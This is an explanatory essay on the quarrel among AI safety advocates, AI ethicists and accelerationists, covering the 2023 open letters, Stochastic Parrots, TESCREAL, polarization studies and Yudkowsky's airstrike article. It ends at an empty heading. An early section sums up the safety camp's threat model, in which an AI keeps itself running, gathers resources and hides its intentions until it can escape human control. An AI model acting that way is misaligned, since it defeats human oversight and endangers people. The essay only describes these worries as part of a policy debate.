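# How AI accelerationists, safety advocates and ethicists escalated their quarrel, and what it did to research and policy

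## The three camps and how a quarrel between them escalates

Since about 2020, three communities have argued in public over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). People in AI safety mainly fear a catastrophe, in which a future system escapes human control or helps someone do enormous harm. People in AI ethics focus more on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the concentration of power in a handful of companies. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and think restraint does more harm than good.

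The three camps have often spoken unkindly of each other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson spent a year working on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Until a few months before he started, he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant much the same thing. In November 2022 he told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other". The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the remark exaggerated but not baseless.

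### What each camp fears, and who pays for it

Häggström summarizes the case for worrying about catastrophe as starting from two premises. The first is that engineers can build, before very long, a machine far better than people at whatever it takes to gain power. The second is that, unless they take great care, the machine may pursue goals quite different from ours. Safety researchers defend the second premise with two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine need not be kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any goal gives a machine reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act. The result would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Häggström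 recommends Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) to newcomers.

The community is older than the books. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces it to the Extropians, a techno-optimist mailing list of the mid-1990s on which the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky became a leading voice. Yudkowsky at first wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. He grew afraid of it over the following years, and the readers of his blog became LessWrong, an online community devoted to clear reasoning. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, reached the same worry by another road: its leading thinkers came to count the lives of future people, and extinction would cancel all of those lives. The movement also brought money. Open Philanthropy, a funder that draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin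 Moskovitz and now calls itself Coefficient Giving, has put more than $530 million into AI risk since 2016. (Justen's own employer takes money from it, as Justen discloses.)

AI ethics took shape in the mid-2010s in universities and AI companies. Research published in 2016 on racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing tools gave it much of its momentum. Its institutions include the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AI Now Institute. Timnit Gebru, one of its leading figures, helped devise model cards, short documents in which developers describe what a model is for and how well it works. She co-led Google's ethics team until 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over the risks of ever-larger language models.

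The ethics camp's main complaint about money is that the safety camp has more of it. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) write that ethicists see safety as better organized and better at recruiting students and placing its people in government. Safety people dispute that any such imbalance exists.

Accelerationists think the greatest threat to a good future is that caution and overregulation will delay or prevent it. Häggström places the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun in this camp. Some accelerationists also suspect the motives of those who urge caution. They expect governments to use AI rules as a means of control, and leading companies to use talk of safety for regulatory capture, that is, to get rules shaped to their own advantage. Effective accelerationism, an online movement begun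 in 2022, turned these views into a creed. Justen thinks its popularity peaked in 2024 and that its outlook passed to the "Tech Right", the part of Silicon Valley that moved toward Donald Trump. According to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, the camp's political money comes largely from venture capital and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

### Where the division into three breaks down

Plenty of people fit two of these descriptions. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and kept racing to build more powerful systems. Anthropic is especially hard to place. Seven senior OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously, and it now builds some of the strongest models in the world. Yudkowsky's circle tends to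 see this as hypocrisy. People closer to Open Philanthropy tend to see a cautious company that can do safety research at the frontier and shame its rivals into behaving better. Moskovitz, who funds so much safety work, was also a major early investor in Anthropic, and Justen puts his stake at more than $500 million.

Alliances between the camps also shift, and Häggström points out that every possible pairing of two against the third has had its advocates. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, LeCun argued alongside Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an ethicist, against the safety advocates Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Häggström, who sympathizes with the safety camp, would like it to join the ethicists against the accelerationists. The ethicist Émile Torres groups the safety and accelerationist camps together because both grew out of the same futurist movements.

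Bristow and colleagues call the usual picture of ethics against safety a caricature and list questions that divide people in other ways, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work or whether it is dangerous to release powerful models for anyone to download. Attempts to group people using data or politics also produce different camps. For *AI discourse analyzed*, a researcher collected 400,000 tweets from about 740 prominent accounts, had an AI model summarize each account's views, and ended up with five groups. These were a pragmatic safety establishment, a more pessimistic safety wing, a group that wanted maximum capability, a group that wanted open models, and a group that doubted the current approach to AI altogether.

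In November 2026 Gage counted six factions in American politics. Besides the Tech Right, safety and ethics, she lists Pragmatists, who work on the text of bills, and two kinds of populist. The AI Populists, mostly on the left, think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. The MAGA Populists, named after Trump's slogan, are on the right and distrust Big Tech. They worry about displaced workers, the power of a small unaccountable elite and the effects on children and families, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. People disagree about who speaks for such a faction. A group called Humans First says it represents Trump's base, but one source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group has any influence in the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026).

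The three camps are a rough guide. They fit the quarrels of 2023 fairly well, partly because the people quarrelling saw each other that way, but they fit the elections of 2026 much less well.

### How one statement becomes a feud

The quarrel usually escalates when someone presents an extreme statement by one member of another camp as what that camp thinks. Members of that camp, knowing that most of them don't hold that view, take this as bad faith and do the same in return. Moderates on both sides then hear a lot of abuse from the other camp. Some harden their positions, and others withdraw from the argument.

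The escalation begins with nutpicking, which means presenting an opponent's most extreme member or statement as typical of the whole group. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on Schneier on Security, contains a mild example. Its section on the safety camp, headed "The Doomsayers", brings in Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire, and Elon Musk's reported ideas about who should have children and who should vote. Both men have had some connection with the camp's ideas, but neither is much evidence of what an ordinary safety researcher believes.

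A writer can also make a statement seem more extreme by shortening it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who now warns about it, said that machines replacing humans as the apex intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. He immediately added that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres quoted the comparison but cut the last fourteen words. The cut makes Hinton sound indifferent to discrimination, when he was ranking two problems, and a ranking is much easier to argue with.

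Bristow and colleagues collected insults from both sides. Ethicists have called fears of catastrophe a fetish, pseudo-religious and untethered from reality, and safety advocates have dismissed ethicists' concerns as "pet issues" or a fight over status. Häggström thinks most of the demands that the other side be quiet come from ethicists. He sympathizes with safety advocates, but says that when he began he expected to find such demands coming equally from each camp.

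By this stage the quarrel has come to involve what political scientists call affective polarization, a dislike and distrust between groups that can grow even when their disagreement about issues stays the same. In science this hostility often takes the form of boundary work, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's 1983 term for scientists' efforts to define who is doing real science. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed the practical usefulness of science when his rivals were clergymen and its purity when they were engineers. AI has its own versions, which let people dismiss an argument without answering it. Häggström describes ethicists who open their talks by ruling out anything that resembles the *Terminator* films. According to Justen, people inside the AI industry take doubts about rapid progress as a sign that academics are out of touch.

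### What researchers have measured

The best evidence for this mechanism comes from party politics. None of the following studies looked at AI's camps.

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. It estimated how sharing varied with the number of emotional words in a post and the number of words about the author's own political side or the opposing one. Each additional word about the opposing side was associated with about 67% higher odds of a share, and this effect was larger for politicians than for news outlets. Each negative emotional word was associated with about 14% higher odds, while words about the author's own side made no reliable difference.

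The study is correlational, and the researchers counted mentions of opponents, such as "Trump" or "Democrats", not insults. They inferred hostility from the reactions, since posts about the other side drew far more "angry" clicks. The pattern also does not always hold. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, a study of partisan accounts in 2024, found that solidarity with one's own side became a much better predictor of engagement just after the attempt to assassinate Trump and just after Joe Biden left the presidential race.

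Mentioning an opponent may still be fair criticism. In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) separated criticism, which objects to what opponents do or think, from antagonization, which treats them as enemies or demeans them. They used a language model to label more than 17 million German tweets on trending topics and estimated that about a third antagonized someone, a higher share than among ordinary German tweets. The line is hard to draw, and the two researchers at first disagreed on 256 of the 1,000 tweets they labelled by hand. Within each political camp, both kinds of opposition spread much better than tweets with neither, so on a platform of this sort, opposing someone can help a post spread even without hostility.

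*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that people reading political tweets consistently saw more outrage in them than the tweet authors reported feeling. The researchers contacted people who had posted about American political controversies and asked them, within 15 minutes of posting, how outraged they had felt. Observers, all of them politically partisan, then judged the outrage in a selection of 30 tweets. The three field studies included 333 tweet authors and 650 observers in total, according to *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (Dolan, 2023). Observers did not overestimate happiness. Those who spent the most time on social media to learn about politics overestimated outrage the most.

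In two further experiments, Brady and colleagues built simulated feeds. Participants who saw a feed full of the tweets whose outrage observers had overrated came to believe that the whole network was angrier, more extreme and more hostile to the other party. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, corrected a processing error that had duplicated observations in the field studies and got the same effects. Some people may have tweeted more angrily than they felt, in which case observers read the tweets correctly but misjudged the feelings behind them. The design can't rule this out, but William Brady told Dolan that it probably explains only part of the gap.

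It may not matter much for escalation which of them is at fault. *Amplification of emotion on social media* (Goldenberg and Willer, 2023) explains that people tend to adjust their own emotions toward what they think their group feels. If they overestimate the group's anger, they conform to an anger that few of their allies feel, and their own posts then mislead the next reader. Some moderates do not conform. In Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged*, Brady asks when moderates adopt the extreme tone and when they leave, and he notes that the average tone gets more extreme in both cases.

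Some of this may carry over to AI, because the camps fight on the same platforms. But the camps are small, their members often share employers and conferences, and Bristow and colleagues observed in 2024 that concern about uncontrollable AI cut across left and right. Such overlaps supply what Bristow and colleagues call surprising validators, people who publicly agree with the other side and so make it harder to caricature.

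### An invented example

A few extreme members can distort how outsiders see a camp. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a camp has 1,000 members who each post once, and that 50 of them are extreme and get ten times as many views per post as the others. If an ordinary post gets one view, the 950 ordinary members get 950 views in total and the 50 extreme ones get 500. An outsider who knows the camp only through these posts would see an extreme one about 34% of the time, although only 5% of the members are extreme.

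If 200 moderates get fed up and stop posting, the extreme share rises to 500 of 1,250 views, or 40%, even though nobody has changed their opinion. The share rises much more if 100 moderates instead adopt the extreme tone and get the reach that goes with it, because 150 people then supply 1,500 of 2,350 views, about 64%.

The result of this example depends mostly on the factor of ten, which is high. If extreme posts had only the 67% advantage that Rathje and colleagues found for a single word about the other side, the original fifty people would supply about 8% of views. In their model, the advantage multiplies with each further word, so a post would need four or five such words to make it tenfold.

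### Four tests of shared understanding

Loud or persistent disagreement need not do lasting harm. As Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* points out, nobody has yet seen the futures the camps argue about. Evidence therefore cannot settle everything, and people fill the gap with philosophy, political instinct or loyalty. Four other developments would be better signs that the camps are losing the ability to agree on facts.

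1. The camps stop reading each other. They cite each other's work less, skip each other's conferences, and know an opponent's argument only from the screenshot that a friend has mocked.

2. They read the same finding by affiliation. Everyone accepts the number, but a person's camp predicts what he or she takes it to mean. The sign is strongest when people had said beforehand what result would change their minds, and then it did not.

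3. Structured exchange fails to bring their beliefs closer. The most demanding form is adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together to find out what evidence would move them. A failure here needs careful reading, because two sides can understand each other perfectly and still differ about values. It is more worrying if, at the end, neither can state the other's reasons in words the other would accept.

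4. The bodies that produce common evidence lose money or trust. A government testing institute can survive one camp's dislike. But if legislators cut its budget because they think it belongs to the other side, or if a camp stops believing its results, the next dispute starts without any figures that both sides accept.

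## The 2023 open letters and the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

In the spring of 2023, two open letters publicly set AI ethics and AI safety against each other. Some of the bitterness came from a 2020 dispute between Google and Timnit Gebru over a research paper.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is about the risks of building ever larger language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Gebru wrote it with Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethics team with her, and the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. They argued that training such models uses a great deal of energy, and that the people most exposed to climate change are unlikely to benefit much. The training text carries the prejudices of whoever wrote it, and there is too much of it for anyone to check. Readers also tend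 to assume that fluent writing comes from someone who means it. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Researchers still disagree about whether that description is right.

Google and Gebru disagree about how she left the company. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the team had shared the paper a day before its deadline, when the rules required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone it had consulted about the paper, and Google accepted what it took to be her resignation. Gebru says that managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names, that she offered to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and that Google cut her off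 while she was still away. She says Google fired her, and Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, still describes it that way. In both accounts she set conditions and talked about leaving, so the dispute is mostly over whether that amounted to resigning. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper came out the following month.

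Many people in AI ethics concluded that a company would get rid of researchers who criticized its main product. The grievance grew in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn that machines might take over, and reporters paid him close attention. When CNN asked him about Gebru and other earlier critics, Hinton said that their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Bristow and colleagues list a related complaint, that companies that penalized staff for raising ethical problems now spend heavily on the problems that worry the safety camp.

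### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not quickly agree on a pause. Other AI research could continue while the labs and outside experts wrote shared safety rules. The signatories also wanted new regulators, audits, liability for harm, watermarks to identify synthetic media, and public money for safety research.

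The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" posed four questions near the top. Two could have come from an ethics conference, namely whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda and whether to automate away even the fulfilling jobs. The others were whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to risk losing control of civilization.

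The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 began by warning of AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence", and the first work it cited in support was *Stochastic Parrots*. That paper, by Gebru and her co-authors, had argued nearly the opposite, that people are too quick to see intelligence in these systems.

More than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed the letter within days. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor.

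The four *Stochastic Parrots* authors replied on 31 March, and Axbom's *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) reproduces the central passage. They called the institute longtermist. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics, and its adherents sometimes imagine trillions of digital people living among the stars. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," the four wrote. Such language, they thought, persuades people that there is a mind behind the text and moves the blame for harm from the builders to the machine. They wanted regulation that focused on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to the summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. (DAIR is the research institute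 Gebru founded after Google.)

They also agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and had proposed some of them, including watermarking, in 2021. Fox Business reported this in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, but the headline, which ends with the word "fearmongering", does not mention the agreement.

Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that citing a paper implies its support only for the sentence that cites it. That rule is fair, but it is a weak defense here because the citation was in the sentence about human-competitive intelligence.

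The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed criticism in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, effects on labour and safety were real risks, but thought the institute had got each one wrong. They worried more about people relying on tools that make mistakes than about malicious propaganda, and more about AI giving employers greater power over workers than about it abolishing jobs.

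For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the letter's earliest signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Most wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Their worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, job losses, concentrated power and environmental damage, which are close to the ethicists' own concerns.

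The sample is small, and people with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Still, it suggests that the ethicists' objections applied more to the letter's text than to the people who signed it.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed, among them Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman had criticized the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the new statement was hardly more nuanced.

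The statement was so short that it asked nothing of anyone. A chief executive could sign it and still approve a bigger training run, which made ethicists suspicious. Bristow and colleagues collect reasons why talk of extinction might suit a company. It makes the product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It may also lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow, and it draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. Even if all of this is true, the danger could still be real. These motives also don't explain why Hinton signed, since he had given up his job at Google to speak freely.

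Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna answered in Scientific American that the real threat is wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, "not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

Some people wanted action on both present harms and future risks. Alondra Nelson, who had worked on science policy in the Biden White House, wrote that both present harms and uncertain future hazards "warrant urgent attention". She had signed a statement against AI harms, and VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* lists Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind among the other signatories. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute itself published a letter with the youth group Encode Justice, proposing three American policies to address present harms and emerging threats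 together.

### TESCREAL

Gebru and Émile Torres wanted to explain why so many people in Silicon Valley talk about utopia and extinction. In a paper they drafted in 2023 and published in April 2024, they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. Extropians and cosmists look forward to posthuman life spreading through space, and singularitarians expect superhuman AI to change everything. The other three groups are rationalists (the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky), effective altruists and longtermists.

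*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's argument. Twentieth-century eugenicists, who hoped to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, developed transhumanism, and all seven movements have close ties to it. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Some people belong to several of the movements. Gebru and Torres also find that all seven are preoccupied with IQ and believe the future holds either paradise or doom. On this reading, the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task, continues the eugenic project of making a superior being.

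Gebru and Torres also argue, on engineering grounds, that nobody can design proper safety tests for a system without knowing what it is for, and that AGI is supposed to be for everything. They therefore want developers to build systems with defined purposes. This argument does not depend on the paper's history being right.

Critics of longtermism base their case partly on what longtermists have written. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres cites two papers by Nick Bostrom. In 2002 Bostrom wanted to keep pre-emptive force available against a catastrophe that could end humanity's prospects, and in 2019 he argued for taking highly invasive global surveillance seriously. Gebru and Torres also cite a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 and apologized for in 2023. Torres has often quoted the longtermist philosopher Nick Beckstead, who wrote in 2013 that saving a life in a rich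 country may matter more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because of its longer-run effects.

Torres's deeper worry is that someone who takes longtermist arithmetic literally could justify almost any harm in the present. In 2013 Bostrom supposed that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. Torres told AFP that longtermism rests on the kind of principles that people once used to justify mass murder and genocide (Boyle, 2023, *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate*).

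Longtermists mostly treat such results as a paradox to solve. These calculations also matter less to AI safety than Torres suggests, because most people in the field think the danger is large and near. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone will die within thirty years has enough reason to worry without counting future generations.

Critics most often say that the paper assigns guilt by association. Many effective altruists buy malaria nets and don't want to settle space. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said: "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." The bundle also groups Yudkowsky, who wants AI development to stop, with Marc Andreessen, who wants it to speed up. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the concept "highly polemical", and Torres replied that this is in the eye of the beholder.

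Intellectual ancestry is weak evidence. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also invented much of the statistics that ethicists use to measure bias. Gebru and Torres accept that people can work toward AGI without holding the seven ideologies, but the acronym is easier to remember than that qualification. The acronym does help outsiders see that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some unusual assumptions, such as that machines will surpass us and that this will decide the future, but it doesn't show what any particular safety researcher believes.

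### The safety camp's picture of ethicists

Safety advocates also explain their opponents away, sometimes by treating the ethicists' scepticism as politics. In a discussion among effective altruists in late 2023, one commenter wrote that Gebru, Meredith Whittaker and others had "bought in" to left-wing ideologies about oppression. The commenter reasoned that they had to oppose the idea of extinction because it would kill everyone equally, which did not fit those ideologies. Others in the discussion pointed out that people with these politics worry a great deal about climate change and nuclear war, which could also kill everyone.

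Like TESCREAL, this argument attributes a belief to the believer's background and ignores the reasons the believer gives. Ethicists doubt that AI will soon escape control because they doubt its makers' claims about its abilities. They may be wrong, and the progress of the past three years has made their view harder to defend, but it is a claim about machines that anyone can examine.

Another caricature reduces AI ethics to a few complaints about biased software. Bristow and colleagues observe that even the polite label "near term" can make ethicists sound short-sighted, although bias and inequality will be around for a long time. Safety advocates have compared work on such harms to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic, which is persuasive only to someone who already believes that AI is heading for catastrophe. The comparison also leaves out much of what ethicists study, including the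 power of AI companies, which safety advocates worry about too.

Critics also accuse AI ethicists of offering anecdotes and never asking how big a harm is. Some ethicists do write that way, but a 2019 study by the physician Ziad Obermeyer and his co-authors measured a harm with stronger evidence than most estimates of catastrophic risk have. They studied software with which American hospitals chose patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because less money goes to the care of Black patients, they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

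Bristow and colleagues add that members of the safety camp have gloated over the press coverage of their ideas, while ethicists who had raised alarms for years struggled for attention and money. This probably galled people who remembered 2020 more than any argument did.

By July 2023 journalists were asking Bender about a "schism" between the two groups. In a post that OODA Loop excerpted, she objected to the word because it implies that the two were once one. She also thought that talk of a schism obscures important research. She was right that the two communities grew up separately, and in many cases they had hardly dealt with each other. This helps explain the quarrel, because the camps had no shared journals or teachers to help settle disagreements, and each had reason to think of the other as a newcomer to its field.

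### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Much of this quarrel rests on the distraction argument, a testable claim that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from present harms. Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called extinction talk a "ghost story" that hijacks attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, warned that it diverts resources and legislators' attention.

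Company executives also made this argument. Nick Clegg of Meta did not want speculative predictions to crowd out nearer problems, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the time spent debating extinction absurd. Their objections complicate the ethicists' view that extinction talk serves the industry.

In the magazine Noema, the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors argued that fear of AI catastrophe could draw attention away from other AI problems, because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. But the attention could instead come from unrelated subjects, such as football, and the fear could make people more curious about AI in general.

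In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms, using three online experiments with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its benefits or about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation. The catastrophe headlines made participants more afraid of catastrophe but did not make them less worried about present harms. They still worried much more about job losses and biased decisions than about catastrophe. Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich's news office that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones (*Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*).

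This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which a frightening headline makes people less concerned about everything else. It is weaker evidence against other versions. The participants saw a handful of headlines, whereas the public in 2023 saw months of them. A survey that asks about each risk also brings each one to mind and lets respondents worry about all of them. Legislators and funders have to choose, because hearing time and grant money are limited. Present harms could therefore drop off an agenda even if the public stayed just as concerned about them.

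*Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), published by the research and advocacy organization AlgorithmWatch five months after the experiments, applies the argument to decision-makers. It objects to putting numbers on the distant future, arguing that such numbers appeal to powerful people because they look rigorous and hide how little anyone knows. Survival also seems a neutral goal because hardly anyone opposes it, so officials can adopt it without the democratic arguments that come with policing or welfare. Surveys of the public cannot test these claims about decision-makers.

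Evidence about money and policy is thinner. In late 2023 a researcher who worked in AI governance and leaned toward the safety camp gathered what there was. The largest American AI policy of the year, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. By contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November were about subjects close to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organizers said that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

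The same researcher looked at Google searches from January 2022 onward, using a statistical model that tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 in searches for Bender. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. The fall for "AI ethics" was statistically distinguishable from zero, but most of the other effects were not. The model assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both kinds of search, which the researcher admitted is certainly false. Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan also gained Twitter followers faster during the wave of extinction coverage than before it.

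Grants to ethics organizations also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

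Funders often take months to decide, so some of these grants may reflect plans that predate the letters. Nobody knows what the foundations would have given without the letters. The figures help to separate two complaints that ethicists tend to make together: that the safety camp has more money, and that this money would otherwise have come to them. The first can be true without the second, because funders such as Open Philanthropy, which entered the field because they feared catastrophe, might have spent the money on pandemics instead.

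A 2025 survey also suggests that the threat of extinction moves the public less than either camp assumed in 2023. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each asking for the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

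The method ranks messages by preference, so one had to come last, and choosing a message in a survey is much easier than writing to a representative. The researchers also campaign for the public to demand rules for AI, and had argued from psychology that people avoid reminders of death. Still, the opposite result would have suited many in the safety camp. The result fits the Swiss experiments, in which people who had read about catastrophe became more afraid of it but still cared more about their jobs.

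A minority does respond to such warnings. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence has about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the institute now lists for the pause letter. For everyone else, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children, hoping that public pressure on those subjects will produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. If safety campaigners follow the advice, they will spend much of their time on harms that ethicists warned about first. Ethicists may not welcome this, since the plan treats those harms as a way to get people to care about something else.

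## The 2023 clash between accelerationists and AI safety advocates

While ethicists accused the safety camp of exaggerating what AI can do, accelerationists accused it of trying to stop the most useful technology in history. Much of the dispute between accelerationists and the safety camp concerned four texts: an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, two essays by the investor Marc Andreessen, and an early statement of effective accelerationism (e/acc). Opponents of each text circulated a shorter and usually more alarming version of it.

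### The airstrike passage

The pause letter, dated 22 March 2023, came out on 29 March. The same day, Yudkowsky explained in TIME why he had not signed it. He thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but that the letter asked for far too little. He expected that "literally everyone on Earth will die" if anyone builds a machine much smarter than people under present conditions. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and to track every sale of GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

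A ban like this fails if one country outside it goes ahead. Yudkowsky therefore wrote that participating countries should fear a breach more than a war, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" and say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear war.

Critics, many of them libertarians, soon said Yudkowsky had called for violence. Others said he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He answered both charges within two days.

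On violence, he replied that every law ultimately rests on force, since people who defy the law go to jail and the police may shoot those who resist. He had learned from George Orwell and Robert Heinlein that a writer should admit this openly. But he distinguished lawful force from private attacks: he thought many American zoning rules were wrong, but did not endorse shooting a city councillor for enforcing them. He added that calling a proposed treaty "violence" might itself encourage terrorism.

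He said he had never proposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant the risk that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after a conventional airstrike on its data centre. He conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

Yudkowsky was right that he had not proposed nuclear strikes. He was less convincing when he suggested that only someone who had been lied to could misread him. He had ranked preventing AI extinction above preventing "a full nuclear exchange", so he should have expected readers to conclude, correctly, that he would risk a nuclear war. He also gave hostile readers another line to quote when, after defending lawful force, he added that "you can make a case for John Brown", the abolitionist who led an armed raid in 1859.

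The underlying disagreement is about how likely the catastrophe is. A commenter who leaned toward e/acc wrote under the LessWrong copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that almost everyone would find the article's proposals deranged if the risk were about 1%, and almost everyone would support a crusade against thinking machines if it were 50% or more. People who quoted only the sentence about airstrikes didn't have to give their own estimate of the risk.

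### Baptists and bootleggers

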